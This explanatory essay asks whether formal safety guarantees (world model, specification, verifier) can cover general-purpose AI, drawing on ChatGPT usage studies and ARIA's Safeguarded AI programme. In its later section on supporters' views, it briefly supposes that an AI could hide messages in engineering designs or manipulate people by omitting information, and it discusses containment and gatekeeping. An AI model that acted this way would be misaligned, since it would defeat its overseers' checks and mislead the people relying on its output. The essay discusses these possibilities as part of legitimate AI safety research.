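# Can formal safety guarantees ever cover most use of general-purpose AI?

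## What is a formal safety guarantee, and what can it be about?

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a system has a certain property. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases somebody thought to try, a proof covers every case its assumptions allow. Engineers have long applied such proofs to aircraft controllers, computer chips and small pieces of critical software, such as seL4, a microkernel (the innermost layer of an operating system). Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), that verified components of this kind withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter.

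Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals to bring this standard to artificial intelligence. The name and definition come from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen others, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. They criticize reliance on testing, pointing out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release and users still found ways around its safeguards within a day. For systems that could do serious damage, they want a stated level of risk and an argument for it that outsiders can check, as there is for a bridge or a nuclear plant. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also lists "guaranteed safety by design", meaning systems that are certain to meet their specification or have a guaranteed probability of meeting it.

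Most people, however, know AI as a general-purpose assistant that takes open-ended requests in ordinary language. It is not obvious what a proof about a conversation would prove, and the answer depends on how a formal guarantee works.

### The three components

Under the 2024 definition, an AI system is guaranteed safe if a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together produce a quantitative safety guarantee for it.

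The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. It takes the present state of the world and an action, and returns what may happen next. Dalrymple and colleagues write it as a function *m*: *S* × *A* → *P*(Δ(*O* × *S*)), where *S* is the set of world states, *A* the set of actions and *O* the set of things the AI can observe. Δ stands for probability distributions and *P* for sets of them. So for each state and action, the model can return a set of forecasts, any of which might be the true one.

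The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. Formally, it assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (the AI's rule for choosing actions) and a world model. The number might be the probability that the voltage on a power line stays within its limits for the next hour. Because the specification depends on the world model, its author can forbid only what the model can represent. For example, a rule against harming people needs a model that includes people.

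Some specifications don't need a world model because they concern only the relation between an AI's inputs and outputs. For instance, one can try to prove that tiny changes to an image never change the label a classifier gives it. Physical safety, however, depends on outcomes outside the AI. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the earlier version of the ARIA plan, grants that input-output rules capture some worthwhile properties, "but not any physical kind of safety".

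The verifier then computes the number, or encloses it in an interval, and the system passes if the result falls in a range that people fixed beforehand. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but checking a finished one is easy and can be done with a few hundred lines of code. This makes the scheme attractive for AI that nobody trusts or understands, because the AI can search for the proof while a small separate program checks it. The guarantee still depends on the world model and the specification, which teams of humans must audit, and on the checker being sound. Openwall (2026) reported that in July 2026 the kernel of Lean, a widely used proof-checking system, accepted a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers.

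The resulting guarantee is conditional. The specification holds if the world behaves in one of the ways that the model permits. In the spring of 2026, a programmer found two bugs that such a guarantee did not cover. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of zlib, a data-compression library, with automatically generated inputs. The verified code ran 105 million times without a memory fault, according to the passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026). One of the two bugs was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the proofs assumed to be correct.

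Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the remaining doubt. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and the proof covers *n* steps, then confidence that the specification will hold in reality should be at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is one in a thousand, this minimum is about 90 per cent for 100 steps but only about 37 per cent for 1,000. One remedy is to approve the system for a short period, verify it again before each renewal, and switch it to a safe mode if verification fails.

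They also answer the objection that no model of the world is ever right. They argue that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least lets others inspect those beliefs. That is fair as a comparison with testing, but writing the beliefs down does not make them any truer, and in some domains nobody can write them down.

### Vague models that are still right

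A model can be imprecise and still support a proof, but it must be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it never rules out anything that can really happen.

Suppose an AI runs the fans in a warehouse full of medicine that spoils at 60 degrees. The world model contains only one claim, that the temperature stays below 50 as long as the fans run at half power or more. This doesn't predict whether tomorrow will be 22 degrees or 49, but it is enough to prove that any schedule keeping the fans at half power will keep the medicine from spoiling. A more exact model that forecast 31 to 33 degrees would be false on a day that reached 36, and a proof based on it would no longer hold, even though the medicine was never in danger.

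The looser a model is, the less the verifier can prove with it. Suppose the next delivery spoils at 45 degrees and the room never actually gets above 35. The model still permits 47, so the verifier cannot approve a schedule that is in fact safe. A model that permits any temperature is sound, since it never excludes the truth, but the verifier can prove nothing with it. A useful guarantee therefore needs a model loose enough to be true and tight enough to be useful. Finding one is easy for the warehouse. For systems with people in them, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. The main difficulty is then deciding how wide that set must be.

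The model may also be wrong, for example because a fire has started next door. To catch this, the designers add a runtime monitor, a program that compares incoming observations with what the model allows. If a warehouse sensor reads 50, which the model rules out, the guarantee no longer holds. The monitor then transfers control from the AI to a backup controller, a simple and well-understood device that turns every fan to full power. If the room cannot warm by more than one degree a minute, and the extra cooling takes five minutes to work, the temperature will reach at most 55. That estimate also depends on a model, but one that makes much weaker assumptions.

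Switching the AI off would often be dangerous, for example in a self-driving car at speed, so the backup has to bring the system to a safe state. Ammann describes the target as a single certificate for the combined behaviour of the main controller, monitor and backup. This also makes the proof easier, because the main controller need not be safe in every respect as long as it never takes the system into a state from which the backup could not recover.

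A system with a guarantee still needs a monitor because the guarantee is conditional, and the monitor checks whether the condition holds. This works only where the model makes predictions that sensor readings can show to be wrong early enough for the backup to respond.

### Grades of guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, and their definition admits more than outright proof.

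The strongest kind of guarantee is a full proof that the system never violates the specification within the world model. At Level 10, the proof is also short enough for humans to read. A sound bound on the probability of failure is slightly weaker but equally rigorous. It guarantees that the true probability, relative to the model, is no higher than the stated one. Regulators already set limits on the probability of failure. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) notes that nuclear standards often demand less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dangerous failure per year.

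Guarantees of convergence rank below that. The verifier produces an estimate of the risk that would approach the right value if the computation ran for ever. Any real computation stops, and nobody knows how close its estimate is without a formula for how far off it can be after a finite time (level 8 on the scale). The paper is slightly inconsistent about this grade. Its definition accepts an "asymptotic guarantee", but its discussion of verifiers reserves "strong guarantees" for levels 8 to 10. The ARIA programme was at first limited to sound bounds, and Dalrymple later widened it to include convergent estimates, provided that the method also actively searches for failures.

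Statistical assurance is weaker still. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and so probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. (At 95 per cent confidence, the limit is about three in a million.) This kind of guarantee doesn't require a model of traffic, but it holds only if the future resembles the past. In their example it might not, because human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues put ordinary testing and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, at the low levels of their scale. They do not count these methods as guarantees, but want them used alongside the stronger ones.

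### Four things a guarantee can be about

The grades describe how strong a guarantee is, not what it is about. People who disagree over how far provable safety can reach are often thinking of guarantees about different things.

Take a hospital manager who uses AI to plan nurses' shifts. She might ask whether eleven nurses are enough to cover the month under the legal rest rules. The reply is true or false, and a proof can establish which: a valid rota shows that eleven suffice, and an exhaustive argument shows that they do not. This is a guarantee that an answer is correct. It requires no model of the hospital, only an exact statement of the question. (The strictest case is a unique-answer task, in which exactly one reply satisfies the statement.)

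Next she asks for a program that will draw up the rota every month. Many different programs would do. She wants a guarantee that the one she gets meets its specification, which is that the output obeys the rest rules for every possible staff list. Someone now has to model the environment the program runs in, though it is narrow and man-made. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating software from one programming language to another. The specification is that the old and new programs behave alike and that the new one is free of certain security holes. The world model consists of constraints on the inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. ARIA has moved in this direction. In its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall as his leading candidate for a first demonstration.

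Now suppose the AI is an agent, a system that acts through tools as well as answering, and that it writes directly to the hospital's calendar. The manager may want proof that it can never open patient records. Such a guarantee, that a system stays within its permissions, can be proved without knowing what goes on inside the AI. *Containment Verification* (2026) sets out the method. The proof allows the AI to attempt any action the interface can express, and it covers only the software layer between those actions and the outside world. The boundary therefore holds whatever the AI tries, on the stated assumption that the boundary in the proof matches the one in the deployed system.

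Finally, a guarantee can be about whether the effects on people and the world are acceptable. This is what the manager cares about most, that nurses do not collapse from exhaustion and patients do not suffer. Such a guarantee needs a full world model that includes fatigue, sickness and winter infections. The 2024 definition also requires this kind of guarantee, since its model must cover all future effects relevant to the specification.

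Any of these four kinds of guarantee can easily hold while another fails. The answer about eleven nurses can be correct, the program flawless and the agent confined to its calendar, and the ward can still be dangerously short of staff in January because nobody modelled influenza. Sometimes, though, limiting what a system is able to do is enough to guarantee an effect. An agent with no means of ordering drugs cannot order the wrong drug. Several of the early applications in the 2024 paper rely on this, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot produce certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably stop working outside a given area. Each guards against a terrible outcome by blocking one narrow and well-understood route to it. This approach no longer works when harm can come by many routes, including ordinary persuasion.

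### A power grid and a resignation

ARIA's supporters often use the electricity grid as an example. An operator must decide, minute by minute, which plants generate and which batteries charge. The world model describes the physics of lines, generators and storage, and represents demand and weather as ranges. The specification comes from engineers who already know what they want. Dalrymple's examples are that the voltage must never drop below a certain level and that there must always be a certain number of minutes of backup power. The AI proposes a way of running the grid, together with a proof that these quantities stay in bounds under all the operating conditions in the model. A separate checker must accept the proof before anyone deploys the system, and operators then monitor whether the real grid still matches the model.

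All three components can be given definite content for a power grid, though nobody has necessarily finished building them. Ammann lists energy dispatch among the possible applications but puts cybersecurity first, and *ARIA SAGEflex*, a project on AI agents for the grid, is based on the observation that a lack of safety guarantees has kept one promising technique out of industrial use. Modelling the grid is hard even though the physics is known. When Dalrymple wrote about the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, experts at the Spanish grid suspected fluctuations in renewable supply and synchronisation problems. The final report by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, was published the following March and found many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected. A proof using a model built on the early explanation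 could have been valid for that model without applying to the real Spanish grid, but engineers can identify and correct such omissions.

Now let someone ask an assistant: "Should I leave my job?"

The specification is an obvious difficulty, because people disagree about what a good life is. Dalrymple and colleagues use "harmful" advice from a chatbot to show how hard a specification can be to write. They sketch a definition on which an action harms someone if the outcome is worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better outcome. For career advice, the default might be the person's present job or the career they once expected, and whether the advice counts as harmful depends on which default is used. But suppose the person settles these questions and says that in two years they want to earn at least what they earn now and be less tired. That is a specification with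 two measurable quantities.

There is still no proof, because nothing connects the sentences in the reply to the person's salary and sleep two years later. The missing component is the world model, which would have to cover how she reads the advice, whether she follows it, what her employer offers when she gives notice, who is hiring, and how her family reacts. Without it, the specification's terms refer to nothing the verifier can compute with, so the verifier has nothing to check even though it works correctly.

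A sound overapproximation would not solve the problem. Such a model would allow that, after reading any reply, she may do anything a person in her position might do. It would therefore include outcomes in which she resigns and regrets it, or stays and falls ill, whether the reply is "stay", "leave" or "I can't advise you on that", so it could not show that any of these replies is safe. Ammann mentions specifications that limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, but a model that permits everything in both cases gives no such limit. Monitoring doesn't help either, because the evidence of error arrives years later and no backup controller can undo her resignation.

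Guarantees about the text of the reply remain possible, such as that it is under 300 words or contains no phone numbers. Some questions in the conversation may also have exact answers. If she has 18,000 euros in savings and spends 1,500 a month, a machine can prove that the money lasts twelve months. But she asked whether she should resign, which is a different kind of question.

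## What do people use general-purpose AI for, and how much of it can be checked?

The missing world model matters more if people often ask questions like the one about resigning. If nearly every request were for code or arithmetic, a method that couldn't check career advice would still cover almost all AI use. Several research teams have published counts of what people ask ChatGPT since 2025, and in all of them code and arithmetic are a small part of the requests.

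### What people ask for

The largest of these studies is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by economists at OpenAI working with academics. The team sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. Nobody on the team read the messages. Software removed names and other personal details, then a language model assigned each message to one of 24 categories, using the ten messages before it as context. The team tested this method by comparing the model's labels with human labels on a public set of conversations. They then grouped the 24 categories into seven topics.

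In mid-2025 about 29 per cent of ChatGPT messages were requests for practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice, health and fitness, and ideas. Writing and seeking information each made up about 24 per cent. Around two-thirds of the writing requests were to change a text the user had supplied, for instance by editing or translating it. Technical help, which covers programming, calculation and data analysis, had fallen from 12 per cent to about 5 per cent in a year. In June 2025, 73 per cent of messages were probably unrelated to paid work, up from 53 per cent a year earlier.

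These figures describe individuals on consumer plans. The sample excludes business and education accounts, users who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, and anyone who opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. It also excludes deleted conversations and banned accounts.

OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular series called Signals. The labelling is still automatic, and the company adds a little random noise to the totals so that nobody can identify a person from them (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people now use ChatGPT, and that practical guidance, writing and seeking information are still the biggest uses. The fastest-growing use is multimedia, such as making or analysing pictures, at 7.8 per cent of messages.

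Researchers outside the company have applied the same categories to other collections of conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) classified 37,845 conversations. Of these, 33.2 per cent were writing, 20.2 seeking information, 16.7 self-expression, 14.7 practical guidance and 9.0 technical help. Self-expression covers greetings and small talk, personal reflection, games and role play. In the global Signals figures that the paper uses for comparison, self-expression accounts for 7.5 per cent and practical guidance for 28.8.

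The sample probably explains part of this gap. The Australian conversations come from WildChat, a public collection whose creators gave people free access to a chatbot built on OpenAI's models in return for permission to record their conversations. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bowling with ChatGPT* that people may behave differently when they know that others will read what they type. They also found that nearly 95 per cent of WildChat's 2.6 million users had only one conversation. WildChat conversations average 1.7 turns (a turn is one request and its reply), compared with 6.0 in the complete ChatGPT histories that 300 volunteers gave the researchers. Those volunteers are not typical either, since each needed at least 100 conversations to take part.

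In the Australian subset, Persian accounts for 11.3 per cent of conversations and Chinese for 5.7 per cent, although far more Australians speak Chinese than Persian. The country label comes from data sent with each request, so a person abroad who connected through an Australian server would count as Australian. Self-expression rose from below 10 per cent for most of 2023 and 2024 to 60 per cent in June 2025. Ma and colleagues suggest that people were broadening their use as they got to know the system, but a change in who was visiting the free website could produce the same jump.

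Donated histories avoid some of these problems. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) covers 202,590 conversations, the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who were paid to share them. Between 55 and 64 per cent of the conversations in each country were personal, and the rest divided about equally between work and coursework. Health was the most common subject in India and Brazil, and translation between Urdu and English was the most common in Pakistan. The participants came from a website for paid online micro-work, two-thirds were men, and many were students, so the results are weak evidence about office workers or whole countries.

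Technical subjects seem to make up a shrinking share of chat conversations. Karnam and colleagues found that the share about programming was 52 per cent lower on GPT-4o than on its predecessor GPT-3.5, and the share about mathematics was 36 per cent lower. The shares about health, role play and mental health were higher. OpenAI also measured a fall in technical help. A likely reason, according to Chatterji and colleagues, is that programmers have moved to tools built into their code editors and to agents that work on their own.

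### What would count as success

Chatterji and colleagues use running to explain the difference between two of their topics. A request for the Boston Marathon qualifying times by age and gender counts as seeking information, and a request for a training plan suited to the runner's goals and fitness counts as practical guidance. Anyone can check the qualifying times against the organisers' table. But two good coaches would write different training plans, and no document shows which is better. A runner might also ask what pace gives a marathon time of three and a half hours, and can confirm with a calculator that the answer is just under five minutes per kilometre.

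Requests like the one about pace have a formal criterion of success, meaning that a machine can decide whether the answer is right once somebody has stated the question exactly. Mathematics, calculation and code with a written specification are in this group. The qualifying times have a partial criterion. The reply can be checked against an outside source, but the check may need a human reader, and the source may be wrong or out of date. Translation is similar, because the original text rules out many versions but doesn't determine a single best one. The training plan has no agreed criterion, and neither do short stories, advice about how to live, or conversation for its own sake.

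Advice based on written rules can also be partly checked. Ma and colleagues found Australians asking about refunds, vehicle warranties and the Privacy Act. A checker can confirm that a section of the law exists and that the reply quotes it correctly, but two lawyers could disagree about whether a fault in a car is serious enough to earn a refund. Ma and colleagues identified 1,288 conversations that explicitly concerned Australian matters, of which 364 were about consumer services, law and government, or immigration. Those 364 are about 1 per cent of the whole sample, though this leaves out questions about the rules of other countries.

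Topic labels are a rough guide to what people use AI for and how much of it can be checked, because one conversation can mix requests of different kinds. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a classifier to label conversations, and one of them read 100 from each country that it had labelled as expressive. Nearly all contained a request, and the personal details were part of what the request was about. One user listed symptoms and then asked what a newly prescribed medicine does. The leaflet in the box explains that, but the user probably wanted to know whether the medicine is right for someone with those symptoms, which the leaflet does not cover.

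Technical help is less formal than it looks, too. Among work-related messages on that topic, Chatterji and colleagues found as many requests for information or advice as for a finished product. Someone who wants to understand how to debug a program is asking for an explanation, and nobody has a specification for a good explanation. Sorting messages by topic can also understate how much is checkable. Many exercises in science, technology, engineering and mathematics have one right answer, yet the classifier is likely to put them under tutoring. These subjects dominate the coursework conversations in all four countries that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied.

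### A low and a high estimate

The Australian study reports enough detail to quantify this sorting. Each remainder in the table is a topic's total minus the categories that Ma and colleagues list separately.

| Use | Share of conversations, per cent | Criterion of success |
|---|---|---|
| Technical help | 8.97 | Formal |
| Seeking information | 20.17 | Partial |
| Translation | 9.06 | Partial |
| Tutoring or teaching | 5.85 | Partial |
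| How-to advice | 5.68 | Partial |
| Editing or critique of supplied text | 8.07 | Open to dispute |
| Fiction | 8.48 | None agreed |
| Other writing | 7.56 | None agreed |
| Other practical guidance | 3.20 | None agreed |
| Self-expression | 16.73 | None agreed |
| Multimedia, other and unclear | 6.23 | None agreed |

The low estimate of the share of use that can be checked is 9 per cent, which counts only uses with a formal criterion. The high estimate is just under 50 per cent, which also counts every use with a partial criterion.

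Whether "most use" is checkable then depends on how editing is classified. Editing requests cover spelling and grammar, which have rules, as well as tone and elegance, which do not. Counting editing as partly checkable raises the high estimate from 49.7 to 57.8 per cent, a majority. Excluding lookups, on the grounds that so much depends on which source one trusts, would lower the high estimate to about 30 per cent. Treating translation as a formal task would double the low estimate to 18 per cent, but that would require an exact definition of a correct translation, which nobody has for ordinary prose.

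Both estimates are generous because they count whole categories. A request to explain a bug has no formal criterion for a correct answer, and a request to recommend a good novel has hardly any criterion, even if the classifier labels it as seeking information. The high estimate also measures only the share of conversations in which comparison with something outside the chat could expose at least some mistakes, not the share in which anyone could prove the answer correct.

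OpenAI's much larger sample supports the low figure. Programming accounts for 4.2 per cent of messages over the year, calculation for 3 per cent and data analysis for 0.4 per cent, a total of 7.6 per cent. Tutoring has a larger share than in the Australian data, at 10.2 per cent. If all tutoring were exercises with one right answer, the formal share would be 17.8 per cent, but much of it is explanation. In ordinary chat, then, a formal criterion exists for less than a tenth of requests, and no plausible reclassification of the topics in these studies raises that above a fifth.

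### Most of what?

All these percentages count conversations or messages, and a different unit can reverse the order of two uses. In the Australian data, translation accounts for about one and a half times as many conversations as tutoring, but a translation takes 1.35 turns on average and a tutoring conversation takes 3.13. Every 100 conversations of all kinds therefore include about 12 turns of translation and 18 of tutoring. Health advice and personal reflection also take around three turns, so counting turns gives more weight to uses that are hard to check. Among the heavy users whose histories Karnam and colleagues collected, ChatGPT acted as an adviser in 47.6 per cent of turns, as an assistant carrying out a task in 38.1 per cent and as a companion in 14.2 per cent.

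Counting people instead of conversations would also change the shares. In the sample from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, the average participant had 162 conversations, but half had 60 or fewer, so the shares mostly describe what the busiest users do.

The choice of product matters even more. Chatterji and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study in which 33 per cent of work-related conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, were about programming, and compare this with 4.2 per cent of messages in their own ChatGPT data. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the ChatGPT figure includes personal messages. Technical help made up just over 10 per cent of work-related ChatGPT messages in July 2025, which still leaves a threefold difference. Chatterji and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the kind of people who choose Claude. Conclusions about "AI use" drawn from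 one company's customers may therefore not hold for another's.

Much programming has also moved out of the chat window. OpenAI's notes to *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, say the series probably underrepresents business and technical use because it leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) adds that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from chat. So technical help can make up a smaller share of ChatGPT use even as the total amount of AI programming rises.

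The effect is likely to be largest when the unit is tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, which companies use to measure its workload. Suppose programming makes up 4.2 per cent of requests, as in the OpenAI study, and programming requests use *k* times as many tokens on average as other requests. Programming's share of all tokens is then 0.042*k* / (0.042*k* + 0.958). The share is 30 per cent if *k* is 10, just over half if *k* is 23, and 81 per cent if *k* is 100. In a simple chat, the model reads the conversation so far and writes a reply. A coding agent reads files, runs programs, reads the error messages and tries again, so a factor well above 23 is plausible for long tasks. Signals reports shares of messages, so its data can't be used to determine the real factor.

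Even if programming takes up most tokens, fewer than half of all tokens may serve a purpose that anyone can check formally. An agent uses many of its tokens on reading, planning and failed attempts. Its final program has a formal criterion only if somebody wrote down what the program must do.

The usage studies offer only indirect evidence about working time. Counting only work-related messages raises writing's share to about 40 per cent in July 2025 and technical help's to just over 10 per cent, with practical guidance at 24 per cent. Writing is therefore the largest category at work, and most writing can be checked against a partial criterion at best. But message counts are a poor measure of time, because someone can request a translation in a few seconds and save an afternoon, while a long conversation about a divorce replaces no work. Elapsed time is also a poor measure. The conversations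 that Karnam and colleagues collected last 16.6 hours on average with only six turns, presumably because people leave a chat open and come back to it days later.

Weighting uses by revenue gives more importance to organisations and subscribers. About 70 per cent of the volunteers in that study used the free version of ChatGPT, even though all of them were regular users, so most of their conversations earned OpenAI no subscription fee. Business contracts and coding tools also bring in revenue, but the consumer figures exclude them. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI gave Americans at least 97 billion dollars of benefit in 2024 beyond what they paid for it. Weighting uses by that benefit instead of revenue would restore much of the importance of free, personal and mostly uncheckable conversations.

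A tiny share of use can account for almost all expected harm, which is the probability of damage multiplied by its size. If one conversation in 10,000 is of a certain kind, that kind accounts for more than half of the total expected harm if it is more than about 10,000 times as harmful as the average of the rest. Usage statistics are a particularly weak guide to such rare, harmful use because their compilers remove much of the relevant material. OpenAI's sample leaves out banned accounts, and the public release of WildChat leaves out conversations that its filters flagged as toxic. These exclusions are sensible ways to protect users and readers, but they make the samples least informative about deliberate misuse.

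### Success and safety

Even for the 9 per cent, a checkable criterion of success does not by itself guarantee safety. Somebody first has to state the criterion in full. One sample request in OpenAI's classifier asks for a Dockerfile, a set of instructions for packaging a program with everything it needs to run. A file that starts the program satisfies that request, but it may also leave the program's database open to the whole internet. Checking that the program starts will not reveal this. To catch the mistake, the user would have had to ask for a secure setup and define what "secure" means.

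Even a complete criterion for checking an answer may not cover the answer's consequences, as with the hospital rota. If a nurse asks for the dose of a drug for a child of 20 kilograms, a machine can confirm the multiplication, but it cannot confirm that whoever weighed the child read the scales in kilograms rather than pounds.

Some requests are easy to check but cause harm when they succeed. A program meant to break into a particular bank's server has a clear test of success, since it either gets in or does not. By contrast, Chatterji and colleagues mention people who ask ChatGPT for funny names for a fantasy football team. No verifier can establish that one name is funnier than another, but it is hard to see how the wrong one could hurt anybody.

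## What do supporters of guaranteed-safe AI say about general assistants?

The people who proposed guaranteed-safe AI do not claim that it could cover most of what people ask ChatGPT. Two leading advocates, David Dalrymple and Nora Ammann, have conceded that a safe chatbot would need a different approach. Dalrymple also argued that the world could prosper without highly capable chatbots, because highly capable AI could do most of its good through narrow, checked applications. He assumed that the most dangerous systems would stay off the open market. By 2026 the UK research agency ARIA had dropped that assumption, and Dalrymple no longer expected every powerful developer to adopt a safe method.

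### The 2024 paper and the debate about it

Dalrymple and colleagues aimed to cover a wide range of AI systems and did not exclude general assistants. They wrote that avoiding harm matters especially for AI "with a high degree of autonomy and general intelligence" and for systems in safety-critical settings. Their example applications include household robots and medical advice, and another of their examples is a chatbot that gives harmful advice.

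Two of the co-authors described a narrower goal in *Guaranteed Safe AI?* (2024), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Ben Goldhaber, of the safety organisation FAR AI, wanted society to know how safe an AI system is "in a specific narrow area". His example was a power network, where the guarantee might be that the chance of leaving the agreed limits is one in a million. Nathan Labenz, the host, thought the value was clear for self-driving cars and domestic robots but "a bit fuzzier" for general language models. He saw the general-purpose world model and the general-purpose specification as open research problems.

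When Joar Skalse announced the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss such proposals, readers immediately asked how it would deal with people. One reply defending the paper conceded that a useful world model might have to describe human behaviour, but said it would be better to avoid this. Designers of warehouse controllers can often avoid it, but designers of chat assistants cannot, because an assistant's words affect the world only through the people who read them.

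Another commenter asked what specification would let an AI radically change a person's ideas without driving that person insane, and doubted that such a specification would be any easier to find than a full statement of human values. If so, guaranteed-safe AI would not avoid the hardest problem in the field, which is making an AI's own values and goals reliably good (ambitious alignment).

The answer appears to be Dalrymple's, since its writer defends his proposals in the first person and mentions funding experiments. He largely agreed, calling ambitious alignment "a necessary prerequisite for the safety of ASL-4+ general-purpose chatbots". (ASL-4 is a level on the scale that the AI company Anthropic uses to match safety measures to dangerous capabilities.) He thought that until ambitious alignment was solved, systems at that level should influence people's minds only by achieving goals that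 people had agreed on beforehand. Under that rule, an AI could change how people live by designing a bridge they had agreed to build, but it should not try to persuade them to want one.

He added that the economy could still grow enormously without the public having direct access to a general-purpose system, though he gave no figures. People could instead agree on specifications and safeguards for particular narrow uses, and the powerful AI would work behind them. He required a proof only for systems above a certain level of capability, so weaker assistants could go on talking to the public with other kinds of assurance.

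The commenter also feared paralysis, in which the safety rules are so strict that the AI can do nothing. Dalrymple agreed that this was the most likely way for the approach to fail. He thought some valuable tasks would still be possible, such as having robots install solar panels without hurting animals or irreversibly damaging existing buildings. These robots would talk to people only through "a highly structured script".

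The script works by removing conversation. If a robot has 60 approved sentences, people can read them all in advance and decide whether any could do harm. Nobody can do this for open-ended text. Even if every reply were 200 words long and drawn from a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there would be 10^600 possible sequences. Most would be gibberish, but there would still be far too many sensible ones to read.

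The commenter was not satisfied, because a malicious system could influence people through the things it makes. Dalrymple had himself raised the possibility that an AI could hide messages in irrelevant details of an engineering design. He expected that training the AI to prefer simple designs would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The commenter replied that an AI can also manipulate people by leaving information out, which adds no complexity, and that penalizing complexity might remove helpful features too. More generally, the commenter argued that a system free to help in ways nobody had considered is also free to do harm.

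That claim is too strong for exact tasks, since a new proof of a theorem can surprise everyone and still be correct. But it describes general assistants well. People value advice partly because it raises points they had not thought of, and a specification written beforehand will not cover those points.

### Which domains suit the approach

Ammann discussed chatbots in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a post in which she spoke for herself and not for all the paper's co-authors. She did not think the approach was promising for building safe chatbots, because natural language is "such an open domain that formally specifying safety seems intractable". She argued that the approach was worth serious investment, but did not claim that it was certain to succeed or that it would address every risk from AI.

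She said the approach generally suits domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as the management and control of electrical grids, supply chains, and research and development. She also pointed to passenger aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles, where engineers already use similar methods or soon could. Besides chatbots, she considered the approach unsuitable for problems that depend on the actions of individual people, unless the law of large numbers makes those actions predictable in aggregate.

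This exception explains why a grid with millions of customers can be easier to model than a conversation with one person. Suppose each household's demand varies independently, with a standard deviation equal to its average. The standard deviation of total demand across *n* households is then 1/√*n* of the average total, or 0.1 per cent for a million households, although nobody can predict when a particular family will switch on the oven. For a conversation *n* is 1, so the variation doesn't average out. The grid calculation fails if people act together, as when millions of viewers put the kettle on after a football match, so a sound model has to allow for such surges.

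A popular assistant talks to far more than a million people, but its developer still can't rely on averages the way the grid operator can. The same model answers everyone, so a flaw in its advice can push many users in the same direction at once. The woman who is thinking of resigning would also learn very little about her own case from a guarantee about the average user.

Ammann gave another reason for keeping conversation out, besides the verifier's inability to check it. She aims the approach at AI that could greatly help malicious people cause large-scale harm but could not yet discover new physics by simulation alone. She expects that systems in this range may understand human psychology well enough to exploit it, so talking to them directly may no longer be safe. She proposes keeping the AI behind a barrier and letting people take out only products that have passed the checks.

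She still expected the approach to apply widely, because teams could use the same process to build many narrow applications in different fields. AI can help write the models, and developers can keep a world model and its specification when they replace the AI system, which spreads the work of building them over several systems. But she did not want to automate the modelling fully, because a misaligned AI could introduce errors. Human experts would still have to audit each model.

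The ARIA-funded SAILS project shows what entering one field involves. According to ARIA, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models, and then looked for the most promising uses. AI should make the modelling cheaper, but the interviews show that much of the relevant knowledge is in people's heads. Such effort is worthwhile when an organisation makes similar decisions every day.

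Safety guarantees for narrow applications are much less useful to someone who asks an assistant about a rash and then about a cover letter, because nobody has agreed on a specification for either. A company could build a program that sends each question to the right narrow application, but many questions belong to several fields or to none. Narrow applications could therefore together cover a large part of the economy's repeated, well-defined decisions and still miss most of the conversations in the usage studies.

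### From replacing chat to securing software

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024. Ammann recalls that it set out to show advanced AI could do valuable work in business and safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. She and her colleagues hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a gatekeeper, a system that checks the AI's outputs before they take effect.

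The programme had three parts: producing the modelling language and other tools, training specialised AI to use them, and applying the results to real problems. ARIA later said the goal of the applications was a way to deploy AI that would be much less risky than "the general-purpose chat API", the interface that outside programs use to send requests to a chatbot's model.

In November 2025 ARIA announced that it would drop the specialised AI systems. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that general models would probably soon acquire many of the skills he had planned to pay for. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools instead.

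At the same time, Dalrymple widened the purpose of the tools. He had designed them for controlling physical systems, and now wanted them to serve software, hardware, groups of AI agents and "more informal knowledge". The last sounds closest to ordinary language, but the nearest thing to it in the May 2026 plan is building scientific and engineering knowledge bases.

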